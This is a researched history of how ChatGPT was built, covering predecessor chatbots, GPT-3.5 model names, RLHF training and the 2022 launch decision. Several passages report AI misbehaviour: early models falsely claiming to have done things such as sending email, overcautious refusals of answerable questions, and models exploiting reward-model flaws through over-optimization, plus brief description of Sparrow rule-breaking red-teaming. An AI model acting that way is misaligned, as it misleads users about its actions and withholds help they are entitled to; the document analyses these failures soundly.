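WebGPT could not hold a conversation. If someone asked how to get rid of moles, it could not ask whether they meant the animals or the marks on their skin, because its commands only let it search, read, answer, or give up on a question as nonsense or controversial. The person also could not ask a follow-up question, since each question started a new run.

Schulman told Patel in 2024 that after the first version of WebGPT, it was clear to him that the next one should be conversational. Question answering "really wants to be in a chat", he said, because people always want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what an ambiguous question means.

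The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, a second-anniversary article from December 2024 that draws on interviews with four members of the ChatGPT team, also traces the product to WebGPT. It says the team was inspired by WebGPT's "conversational interface" and began connecting a similar one to GPT-3.5, under the working name "Chat with GPT-3.5". That description doesn't match the system in Nakano and colleagues' paper, which took one question and returned one answer. Schulman's account, in which WebGPT lacked conversation, fits the paper better.

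The contributor list in ChatGPT's launch post supports the link between the projects. It begins with Schulman and includes Christina Kim, Jacob Hilton and Long Ouyang, all of whom co-wrote the WebGPT paper. It also includes Jacob Menick, who had been first author of a paper on GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supported its answers with quotations much as WebGPT did.

### Google's chatbots

Other companies had been building chatbots for some time. Schulman told Patel that Google's Meena and LaMDA were very good at chat, but that the examples in the papers showed "fun applications" in which the model pretended to be a character. He wanted a more functional assistant that could help him refactor his code (reorganise a program without changing what it does).

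His description suits Meena well. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced this 2.6-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation and meant to talk like a person. Judges rated whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. The researchers included the second question to catch evasive bots. To demonstrate the problem, they made a bot that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement, and judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific. The average of the two percentages was 79% for Meena, 86% for people and about 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested.

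Neither question measures whether the bot helped the user. In one test conversation, the bot has said it likes science-fiction films and must name a favourite. The researchers' example of a good reply is that it loves *Back to the Future*. A bot could do well on this test by inventing a consistent personality.

LaMDA, which Google described in January 2022, fits Schulman's description less well. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained a model with 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and ordinary web text. They tried it in education and content recommendation, where they measured whether its answers were correct and useful. They also gave it roles by starting it off with a few turns of suitable dialogue, and measured how consistently it kept to them. When crowdworkers checked its factual claims, they skipped those made for "an improvised persona",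 such as "I baked three cakes last week".

LaMDA also had tools similar to WebGPT's browser. The model drafted a reply, queried a search system, a calculator and a translator, and then rewrote the draft using the results. When asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, it first wrote that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was largely over before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, it replaced this with the fact that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. With the tools, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies in which LaMDA made claims about the world.

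Google's crowdworkers labelled each reply yes or no for qualities such as sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and the model learned to predict these labels for its own candidate replies. It discarded the replies it rated unsafe and sent the highest-ranked of the rest. Google selected among several answers, as OpenAI did with WebGPT, but unlike OpenAI it did not ask people which of two replies they preferred or use reinforcement learning.

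### Assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic published a plan much closer to Schulman's in the same month as the WebGPT paper. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) proposed a helpful, honest and harmless general-purpose assistant that would hold open-ended conversations and help with any task involving text. Its definition of helpfulness included asking relevant follow-up questions when the assistant needed more information, which was one of Schulman's two reasons for moving to chat.

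Their first method was a long prompt. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a good assistant, about 4,600 words in total, and placed them before the user's message. OpenAI's API customers had used the same technique with a line or two of description. With the longer prompt, Anthropic's models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though the assistant never refused a dangerous request in the 14 conversations. The smallest models did worse on other tests with the prompt, while the largest, with up to 52 billion parameters, lost little or nothing.

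Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting could go much further, because a model that imitates a humble expert may still not be honest about what it can do. They also found that learning from preferences worked much better than imitation where answers could be ranked from worse to better. Their interface already asked people to choose between two replies, and in 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant with reinforcement learning on such choices.

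DeepMind's Sparrow followed in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) set out to train a system for "information-seeking dialogue", meaning conversation that answers a user's questions and follow-ups. They started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and let it use Google Search. In a sample conversation about the International Space Station, the user asks "What do they do up there?", and Sparrow uses the earlier turns to identify "they" as the astronauts before it searches.

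Sparrow's human feedback came from two tasks. In one, people chose the best of several replies, with any search results shown beside them. In the other, they received one of 23 written rules, such as a ban on threats or financial advice, and tried to trick the system into breaking it. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the preferences and the rule violations, then used both in reinforcement learning. When Sparrow answered a factual question with evidence, people judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

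One rule forbade Sparrow from claiming preferences, feelings or opinions. The reply about *Back to the Future* that would have earned Meena credit in 2020 would have broken this rule. Researchers at three companies had moved from a chatbot that passes for a person towards an assistant that answers questions and does tasks, and OpenAI was not the first of them to describe such an assistant in print. DeepMind's Sparrow combined conversation, web search and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main elements of Schulman's plan. DeepMind presented Sparrow as research and warned that the rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement" before anyone used them in the real world.

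### The GPT-3.5 models and their names

WebGPT was a fine-tuned GPT-3. Schulman's team had a newer base model, GPT-3.5, for WebGPT's conversational successor. By Schulman's account, GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022. Developers were using a related model by that spring, but few could have known, because OpenAI sold it as text-davinci-002 and did not use the name GPT-3.5 publicly until late in the year. The name appeared on a documentation page called *Model index for researchers*. OpenAI has since taken the page down, but copies of the text survive, including a Chinese version on cfanz.cn and an English extract on scuttle.klotz.me.

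In the index, GPT-3.5 is a series of models trained on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021". (The Chinese version reverses the date and has the training begin in that quarter.) Three of the models date from before ChatGPT:

| Model | Date | Training after the base stage | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | None; this is a base model | API, still in service in June 2023 |
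| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | SFT on contractors' demonstrations and on model answers rated 7 out of 7 | API, still in service in February 2023 |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT | PPO with a reward model | API, due for retirement by January 2024 |

The dates in the last column for the first two models come from two OpenAI fault notices, *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) and *Degraded performance on text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002* (2023). These notices at least prove that the models were running. A later edition of the index added a fourth model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which OpenAI had optimised for chat.

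The names are misleading. Despite its prefix, code-davinci-002 was a general base model rather than a specialised programming tool, and OpenAI made text-davinci-002 from it. It is the only base model listed in the series, so it is the most likely starting point for ChatGPT, although Schulman said only "GPT-3.5" without giving an API name.

The name "InstructGPT" is more confusing. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, as OpenAI said in its January 2022 announcement. Two months later, OpenAI applied the same label to text-davinci-002, which had a different base model. OpenAI's index calls it "an InstructGPT model based on code-davinci-002". After that, InstructGPT could mean a fine-tuned GPT-3 or a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and staff and journalists used it for both. According to the commentary that accompanies the index on cfanz.cn, InstructGPT and ChatGPT are together sometimes called GPT-3.5.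 "GPT-3.5" identifies the base model, while "InstructGPT" describes what OpenAI did to a base model afterwards.

The index also matches models in OpenAI's papers with the nearest ones on the API. It matches the supervised 175-billion-parameter model in the InstructGPT paper with davinci-instruct-beta, but lists "no close matching model" for the final InstructGPT model of that size.

Comparing successive API models does not cleanly isolate the effect of the new base model or of PPO. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by the same supervised method but from different bases, so differences between them might reflect the new base. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 belong to GPT-3.5, so differences between them might reflect PPO. But OpenAI warned in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so models trained by the same method might have learned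 from different data. It described text-davinci-003 only as "an improvement on text-davinci-002", which leaves open what else had changed in the intervening months.

The model text-davinci-003 came from the separate effort on instruction-following, not from the chat project. Schulman remembered it as good at writing and poetry. People later disagreed about how close it already was to ChatGPT.

### Coding help and the retreat of browsing

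OpenAI had built a specialised programming model, the 12-billion-parameter Codex, in 2021. GPT-3.5, whose training data also included code, handled both ordinary language and code well. Schulman told Patel that his team "quickly realized" it was good at helping with programming, which was one of the things that excited them about the project.

Programming also works better as a conversation than as a single question. A person can paste in a function, ask for a change, run the result and come back with the error message, and each step depends on what came before. Schulman had found this sort of work missing from the examples in Google's papers. WebGPT's training had hardly included it, since nearly all its questions came from a forum for simple explanations.

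The team kept browsing as a feature of the new assistant for a time, then gave it less attention. Schulman explained two years later that GPT-3.5's "internal knowledge was so good" and that browsing "wasn't the most interesting thing" about the assistant.

Even good internal knowledge could replace only part of what browsing had provided. A model trained on text from before the last quarter of 2021 has no information about later events. LaMDA's developers had given the example of the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age, which changes every year, so a memorised answer goes out of date. WebGPT's quotations had also let contractors check answers during training and readers check them afterwards. A chatbot without quotations could answer questions on far more subjects than WebGPT had been trained for, but its users had no sources to help them tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

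## How the chat model was trained in 2022

Schulman's team worked on the conversational assistant for most of 2022. OpenAI never published a paper about it, and the fullest official description of the training is a short passage in the launch post. OpenAI wrote there that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". The main difference was that the model now learned from whole conversations as well as single requests. An invented conversation about a houseplant illustrates each stage.

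### One person writes both sides

A trainer (OpenAI's word for the people who did this work) might start as the user and type that her basil is turning yellow. Then she plays the assistant. She is shown a model's draft reply, such as a list of six possible causes, which she may use, rewrite or ignore. She thinks a good assistant would find out more first, so she instead asks how often the plant gets water and whether the pot has holes. As the user, she answers that she waters it daily and that there are no holes. As the assistant, she explains that the roots are probably sitting in water and recommends a pot with drainage. As the user, she then asks the assistant to order one, and as the assistant she replies that it can't order anything but can describe what to look for.

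In the usual form of supervised fine-tuning, this conversation supplies three examples, one for each of the assistant's messages. In each example, the model receives everything before the message and learns to predict the message. It has to use the earlier turns to predict the last message, because the final request does not mention basil or drainage.

OpenAI said only that the drafts were meant to help trainers compose their replies. They may also have made the replies easier for the model to learn, because a trainer who edits a draft stays closer to what the model can already write than one who starts from scratch. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that a model has trouble fitting purely human-written answers, even very good ones, because they may be beyond what it can produce. For anyone building a similar chatbot without reinforcement learning, he recommended several rounds in which people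 edit the model's own outputs.

OpenAI mixed the new conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, which it had converted into dialogue. The request to explain the moon landing becomes a user's message, and the contractor's answer becomes the assistant's reply. Other prompts, such as a customer's half-finished story, are harder to convert because they contain no user speaking to an assistant, and OpenAI did not explain how it handled them. Schulman said that the instruction data and the chat data came from separate efforts, and that his team combined them to get "the best of both worlds". The team apparently did this after August 2022, by which time GPT-4, a much stronger base model, had finished training and drawn most of the company's attention away from chat.

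### Ranking a message from the middle of a conversation

For the comparisons, trainers talked to the chatbot itself, so the model wrote the assistant's messages. OpenAI picked one of these messages at random, had the model write several alternatives to it, and asked trainers to rank them. Suppose the chosen message is the reply to the user who wants a pot:

| Reply | Trainer's rank |
|---|---|
| Explains that it can't place orders and recommends a pot with holes and a saucer | 1 |
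| Opens with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", explains that it can't place orders, and stops | 2 |
| Describes a dozen kinds of pot at length and ignores the request to order one | 3 |
| Claims that the pot is on its way | 4 |

The four replies form six pairs, and the reward model learns from them just as it did for InstructGPT. The only change is its input, which is now the whole conversation up to that point followed by one of the replies.

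Random selection spreads the feedback over the beginnings, middles and ends of conversations, and exposes the model to its own mistakes. In the demonstrations, a person wrote or approved every earlier message, but in these comparisons the chatbot's earlier replies were its own. If it had told the user to water the basil more, the trainer would be ranking replies that followed bad advice, and could give the top rank to one that corrected it. OpenAI claimed in the launch post that the dialogue format let ChatGPT "admit its mistakes", and comparisons like this gave it a chance to learn to do so.

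The trainer judges one message at a time. In an interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley after ChatGPT's release, Schulman described the models as trained to produce "a single message that gets high approval from a human reader". The reward does not depend on whether the advice works or whether the user has what she needs later in the conversation.

### Several rounds of reinforcement learning

The PPO stage worked as it had for InstructGPT, except that the model replied to a whole conversation instead of a single request. As the model answers the request for a pot many times, replies that claim to have ordered one score badly and become rarer, while replies that decline and give advice become more common.

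OpenAI then collected new comparisons and repeated the process. Schulman explained why in an interview with Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast *TalkRL*, shortly before ChatGPT's release. After some reinforcement learning, the model has exploited some of the reward model's flaws, and its answers no longer resemble those used to train the reward model. People therefore have to compare pairs of the new answers. In the houseplant example, the first round might train the model to give detailed advice instead of a curt refusal. Soon nearly all its replies are detailed, but a reward model trained on few comparisons between two detailed replies is unreliable at ranking them. A second set of human rankings can correct it.

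OpenAI never published how many conversations the trainers wrote, how many rankings they made, how many parameters ChatGPT had or how many rounds of training it went through. The launch post also omits the proportions of the two datasets in the mix, the PPO settings, and any equivalent of the preference tests in the InstructGPT paper. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the training or measure what each part of it contributed. Most of the evidence about those contributions comes from what team members said afterwards.

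### What the dialogue format changed

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in *MIT Technology Review*, draws on interviews with four people who worked on ChatGPT. One of them, the researcher Liam Fedus, recalled that the team had added some conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit", and had not wanted to present the result as a fundamental advance. He said the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Fedus gave no figures, and the team had changed the data and the training process together, so this is his judgement from watching the model improve rather than the result of a controlled test.

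Schulman told Patel that the instruction models' task was in effect to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", which he called poorly defined and confusing for both the model and the people labelling its data. If a customer's prompt broke off in the middle of a story, for example, a helpful completion might continue the story, comment on the draft or explain a difficult passage. Two careful contractors could choose differently, and the model would learn from both. With chat, Schulman said, "people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like". Trainers would not need instructions to know that it shouldn't falsely claim to have ordered something. Schulman said that, as a result, the model had a much more coherent personality and it was easier to reliably get sensible behaviour from it.

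The model's confusion comes from its original training. In a longer transcript of the Chauhan interview on Hugging Face, Schulman describes a base model as a kind of ensemble of everyone who has written on the internet, so it has to guess whose text it is continuing. Training on instructions reduces this uncertainty, but an instruction can be almost anything, including a request to continue a chat between two other characters. In the dialogue data, the model always writes for the same character.

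Once the model had learned that character, small additions to the data could affect behaviour they did not directly cover. Schulman told Patel that early versions would claim to have done things they could not do, such as sending an email. The team wrote examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked such an ability. As far as he could remember, about 30 were enough, even mixed in with all the other data, and the model also stopped claiming many abilities that the examples had not mentioned. He compared this to the way a model fine-tuned only in English behaves sensibly in Spanish, because it "latches onto the right, helpful persona". The chat format may not be the only reason so few examples were enough, since Schulman also said that stronger models need less data to learn a behaviour, and GPT-3.5 was stronger than GPT-3.

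His claim about the trainers is harder to check because OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT's trainers agreed with each other, although it had published that figure for InstructGPT's contractors.

The launch post includes one comparison between the two models. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to visit. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to pretend and described how he might be surprised by skyscrapers and smartphones. ChatGPT treated the prompt as a possible mistake or joke, rather than continuing it as a story as InstructGPT had. Because OpenAI chose the example and did not specify which InstructGPT model it used, the comparison illustrates the change but does not show how large it was.

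### Refusals and a stock phrase

OpenAI had left refusals for later work when it developed InstructGPT, and took them up with ChatGPT. Leike told Heaven that the team still wanted the model to be helpful, truthful and nontoxic. Other requirements were specific to an assistant. The model should ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, and make clear that it was an AI system. It should not claim an identity or abilities that it lacked, and it had to refuse requests for things it wasn't supposed to do.

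Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that through training on human preferences the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior". Her description is compatible with Leike's if "automatically" means that the refusals came from people's rankings and not from a separate set of rules in the software. OpenAI also ran a separate filter, its Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, and cautioned that it would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

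The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" came from the same rankings. According to Leike, nobody had explicitly put it in, but it was "one of the things the human raters ranked highly". Agarwal thought so too. The raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but they also began to favour what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you are not.

Preferring replies that say the chatbot is a language model is reasonable when a user has mistaken it for a person or a shopping service. But the reward model is trained only on which reply was preferred. If replies with this stock phrase are repeatedly preferred to replies that make false claims, the reward model may score the phrase itself highly. PPO will then make the phrase more common even in conversations where nobody was confused, such as when a user asks about yellow leaves. In the launch post,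 OpenAI listed this phrase among those that ChatGPT overused.

The trainers' choices affected ChatGPT's politics as well as its manners. Schulman admitted to Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe those politics, and that OpenAI could have made better decisions when it collected the training data.

### Confident errors and needless caution

The first limitation in the launch post is that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix.

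One problem was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. A trainer who doesn't know the right answer will tend to prefer the more convincing one, and ChatGPT's answers, unlike WebGPT's, came without quotations. But Schulman told Chauhan that he thought a language model has some internal representation of what is true, which would give training something to build on even when nobody checks the facts.

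Another reason was that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. The best answer depends on what the model has already learned, but trainers write answers from their own knowledge. Suppose a trainer correctly writes that the library in her home town opened in 1911. If GPT-3.5 never learned that fact, it has no way to work out the year. The example can still teach it to give a definite year when someone asks when a small library opened, so it will guess one for the next town too.

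*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, describes the general problem. A model that imitates a better-informed person in effect guesses the missing information, then acts as confidently as if it had seen it. Nothing in the answer reveals that the model guessed. When the model knows more than the person, it learns to be underconfident. For example, if a trainer writes that she doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso, a model that does know it learns to hold back. The post argues that reinforcement learning can correct both errors, since overconfidence and underconfidence should each lower the reward. This requires an accurate reward, and a learned reward model introduces errors of its own.

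The remaining reason was that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. In an early case, InstructGPT had declined to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. When a model replies that it doesn't know, a trainer can't easily tell whether it lacks the fact, so rewarding such replies suppresses good answers along with bad ones.

A coding conversation in the launch post contains an error of this kind. A user asks why code in the programming language Go doesn't work as expected. ChatGPT first asks for more context, as its developers wanted. It then suggests that a channel, which passes messages between parts of the program, "is never closed", and recommends a line to close it. The user's code already includes an instruction to close that channel when the function ends, and closing a channel twice makes a Go program crash. ChatGPT calls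 this only a potential issue, but its statement about the code is false, and a reader who doesn't know Go would have little reason to doubt it.

Schulman was nevertheless encouraged. He told Patel that while developing the chat model he had realised that simple methods could greatly reduce flaws such as blatant hallucination (making up facts), though not remove them. He described ChatGPT to Manke as "maybe slightly above threshold" in this respect.

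OpenAI did not explain two other limitations. ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. It also usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked, although the ability to ask clarifying questions had been one of Schulman's reasons for building a chatbot. The ranking procedure may be partly responsible for the guessing. Trainers ranked single messages, and a clarifying question helps only after the user replies, so it can seem less helpful than a full answer that happens to fit.

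### Long answers and over-optimization

OpenAI called ChatGPT "often excessively verbose" and attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to over-optimization of the reward model.

Schulman had described the preference to Chauhan before the launch. He was not very worried about random disagreement between raters, because a large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one. He worried more about consistent biases, such as people often preferring longer answers, because collecting more data does not average them out. A developer can instruct raters to reward brevity, but Schulman said the instruction manuals were becoming unwieldy as the researchers added special cases. A rater might also spend half an hour on one comparison, and training would use only a single bit of information from it, namely which answer won. That bit does not show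 whether the answer won because it was thorough or because it was long. Separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and accuracy had brought little improvement.

Over-optimization occurs when the model exploits the reward model's errors. This danger had led OpenAI to penalize InstructGPT for drifting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in October, the month before ChatGPT's release. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a model in place of the human judge. The 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study became the "gold" standard, whose preferences counted as correct by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first,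 then fell even as the smaller reward model's score continued to climb.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)
$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the model's own answers, of the log probability ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. $\alpha$ reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimization reduces the gain. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score is 1 at a distance of 1, peaks at about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and returns to 0 at 7.4. Past that point the model is worse than before reinforcement learning began. Best-of-n selection, the method behind the best version of WebGPT, produced a similar rise and fall.

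Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not improve the score the model reached for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

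They attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and gave length as an example. If longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the language model keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. They reported seeing this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

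By the same equation, if developers divide a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than after a single run. With the invented values above, a single run to a distance of 3 ends at about 1.35, while three runs of distance 1 end at 3. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues had tested.

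More rounds would not correct the trainers' own bias, however. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so the experiment could not cover cases where people choose an answer that isn't what they really want. If trainers favour long answers, new rankings will reflect that preference, and further training will strengthen it. OpenAI's two explanations for verbosity therefore call for different remedies: new comparisons for over-optimization, and better instructions to trainers for the bias.

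*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* later found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted it with the same equation. It also reported that correcting for length did not relieve over-optimization and might even worsen it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization (2026)* points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect. Even with such a law, nobody outside OpenAI could calculate how close ChatGPT came to the peak of its curve, because the company hasn't disclosed how many comparisons it used.

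### The people who built it

Schulman led the reinforcement-learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke. The launch post credits 87 people. The eleven names after his are in alphabetical order by first name, and then the order breaks. These twelve people may have been the core group, though OpenAI did not explain the arrangement. Fedus and Barret Zoph are among them.

The InstructGPT researchers appear further down, with Long Ouyang 31st, Ryan Lowe 37th and Jan Leike 49th. Nine of the InstructGPT paper's twenty authors are among the 87, as are nine of the WebGPT paper's eighteen. Schulman, Hilton and Ouyang worked on all three projects. A place in the credits does not show how much someone did. Schulman, for example, is listed on the InstructGPT paper, but he told Chauhan that he "wasn't a core contributor" to that work and had mostly helped with the reinforcement-learning infrastructure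 and some details of the training.

Schulman told Manke that RLHF came from OpenAI's safety team, not his own, and that he had decided to "jump on the bandwagon" because he saw the method's potential.

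## The decision to release a research preview

In August 2022, while Schulman's team was still developing the chat model, OpenAI finished training GPT-4. Schulman told Patel that the company's main reinforcement-learning effort at the time was on the instruction-following models, because those were the ones customers used. That effort produced the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. They were very good, and "everyone got really excited". But they also made up a lot of facts and sometimes produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs", so OpenAI could not release them yet.

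"People forgot about chat for a little while after that", he said. His team kept working on a system that was closer to release than GPT-4 but ran on a model OpenAI had already surpassed.

### About fifty testers

The team gave its prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Nick Turley, who became head of product for ChatGPT, told The Verge that he emailed each of them every day. By 2024 Fedus could not recall exact figures, but thought that about five of the 50 used the chatbot daily. Christina Kim remembered two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

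OpenAI's staff later gave very different accounts of this test. Greg Brockman, the company's president and a co-founder, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that the testers had not embraced the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped, because they didn't know what to talk to it about. Schulman told Heaven that testers had "positive impressions of the product", and Fedus said that the private beta had made the team confident that people might really enjoy it.

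Fedus's estimate of daily use fits both versions. Most testers found no daily use for the chatbot, while a few could hardly stop using it. But the sample was a tiny group of acquaintances, and the two founders may have made up two-fifths of the daily users. According to The Verge, the team only later saw the pattern as a sign that people would keep using the chatbot. Some of the confidence Fedus described in March 2023 may therefore have come from the chatbot's success after launch.

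Brockman's complaint also shows how users' difficulty had changed since 2020. GPT-3's first customers knew what they wanted but struggled to write a prompt that would produce it. The 2022 testers could ask in plain words, but when they faced an empty chat window, they didn't know what to ask for.

OpenAI had already shown a chatbot in public earlier in 2022, at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers. The Verge reports that the demo generated "virtually no buzz".

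### Meeting bots, coding tools and expert chatbots

The team debated making a single-purpose tool for meetings, writing or coding. This would have solved the testers' problem of not knowing what the chatbot was for, but Schulman argued for keeping it general.

Kahn reports that OpenAI turned for a while to a narrower approach, chatbots that would help professionals in specific fields, and that the effort ran into trouble partly because it lacked suitable training data. The training method helps explain the shortage, since demonstrations and rankings for an expert chatbot would have to come from experts, whereas almost anyone can judge whether a recipe is clear.

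In February 2023, Forbes described a more deliberate change of plan. It reported that "Altman and company" decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on alternatives for particular fields, which then failed to catch on inside OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). Brockman told Forbes that no one at the company had been "that enamored" of the chatbot or had thought it really useful. Nolan, in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*, repeats Forbes's report that OpenAI set the chatbot aside around the time Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, became popular after its August release.

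That is also when GPT-4 finished training, so Schulman and Brockman appear to be describing the same lull. Schulman attributed it to excitement about a better model, and Forbes to a decision by management. Both could be true, but in Schulman's account his team kept improving the chatbot that autumn while others paid it little attention, whereas in Forbes's account the company had set the project aside.

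*Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, a summary of an interview with Turley, traces ChatGPT to a hackathon. Volunteers from across the company spent a couple of months building prototypes, including meeting bots and coding tools. According to the summary, people who tried a prototype always started using it for everything else the model could do, so the volunteers concluded that they should release something completely open-ended.

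The sources give three reasons for dropping the specialised tools: OpenAI lacked the data, its own staff weren't interested, and testers wanted to do more than the tools were meant for. The third explanation, Turley's, is the most flattering to the product he went on to run, and he gave it long after the product had succeeded. It does fit the behaviour of the two founders, who are unlikely to have spent 12 hours a day just summarising meetings. But it is hard to reconcile with Brockman's recollection that testers of the general chatbot didn't know what to do with it. People may have found it easier to think of new uses once a particular task had got them started.

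The volunteers also wanted feedback that the API could not easily provide. Developers had built applications on particular models, so changing a model could break them, which slowed OpenAI down. The developers also stood between OpenAI and their users, so if a customer of a writing app disliked a paragraph, OpenAI might never hear about it. With its own chatbot, the company could see what people asked and change the model without breaking anyone's software.

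### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

By November, OpenAI had strong reasons to wait. GPT-4 was coming, and the company was developing web browsing and code execution for it, so a chatbot launched on GPT-3.5 would soon be out of date. Kim and Fedus told The Verge that some colleagues wanted something more polished, especially after watching other companies' unfinished bots fail. The team also saw chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedents.

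In November 2022 Meta, a much larger company than OpenAI, took its AI system Galactica offline because it had generated false research. Fedus recalled a year later that this happened just a week before ChatGPT's launch, according to Teo in *ChatGPT just turned one*. His timing would put the withdrawal in the middle of OpenAI's preparations, while The Verge lists it among the team's worries when it was deciding whether to launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though it had the same tendency to produce plausible falsehoods.

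Competition was a reason to hurry. In 2023, the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose described the release as an executive's order prompted by fear of rivals. The Verge, citing the newspaper's reporting, says some team members worried that competitors would release a new wave of bots first. The Atlantic reported in November 2025, in a passage reproduced in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, that some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman pressed on, "hoping to beat a competitor to market" and to see how ordinary people would use the technology.

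The worry had some basis. DeepMind had described its Sparrow chatbot in September, and Anthropic had a chatbot called Claude. But Anthropic had decided against releasing Claude and changed its mind only after ChatGPT came out, according to *Decoding Intentions*, a paper co-written by OpenAI board member Helen Toner and reported on by The Decoder. OpenAI's staff may not have known that Anthropic was holding Claude back.

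Forbes added that tools such as Stable Diffusion had made the field "explode", which suggested that the public would try an AI product if someone offered one. Kahn raised the less flattering possibility that OpenAI wanted publicity because it was raising a large sum of money. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was coincidental, and the only evidence his article offers against this is the dates.

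### Who made the decision

The accounts of the decision differ on who made it and why:

| Account | Who or what settled the matter | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times, 2023 | An executive's order | Fear that rivals would launch first |
| Brockman to Kahn, January 2023 | OpenAI, after the tests and the expert chatbots had disappointed | Close to a last resort |
| Forbes, February 2023, quoted by Willison | OpenAI, reversing its decision to shelve the chatbot | Failure of the alternatives, and public excitement about AI tools |
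| Fedus and Kim to The Verge, December 2024 | Schulman's deciding vote, with Altman's support | Getting AI into people's hands quickly |
| Turley, in *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* | The volunteer team's own conclusion | Users wanted an open-ended tool, and OpenAI wanted their feedback |

Some of these differences reflect each person's role at OpenAI. Fedus and Kim worked on the chat model with Schulman and saw him win an argument within the team. Brockman described the company's choices among several projects. Staff outside the chat team might well have experienced the same choice as an order from leadership.

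Another New York Times article supports the view that Schulman and Altman both had a role in the decision. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), the newspaper reported that ChatGPT came out about two weeks after Altman approved the launch. The Verge says that Schulman made the final call with two weeks of November left. Schulman could have pressed for the release and chosen the date, and Altman, as chief executive, could have approved it. It would then be fair to say that Schulman's vote decided the team's debate, though the company could not have launched without Altman.

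*Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's 2025 podcast interview with Turley, gives a slightly shorter period of ten days from the decision to ship to Altman's announcement on Twitter. Ten days before the launch was 20 November, and two weeks before was 16 November. The difference is small enough that it could come from rounding, or from treating the approval and the start of the final work as separate events.

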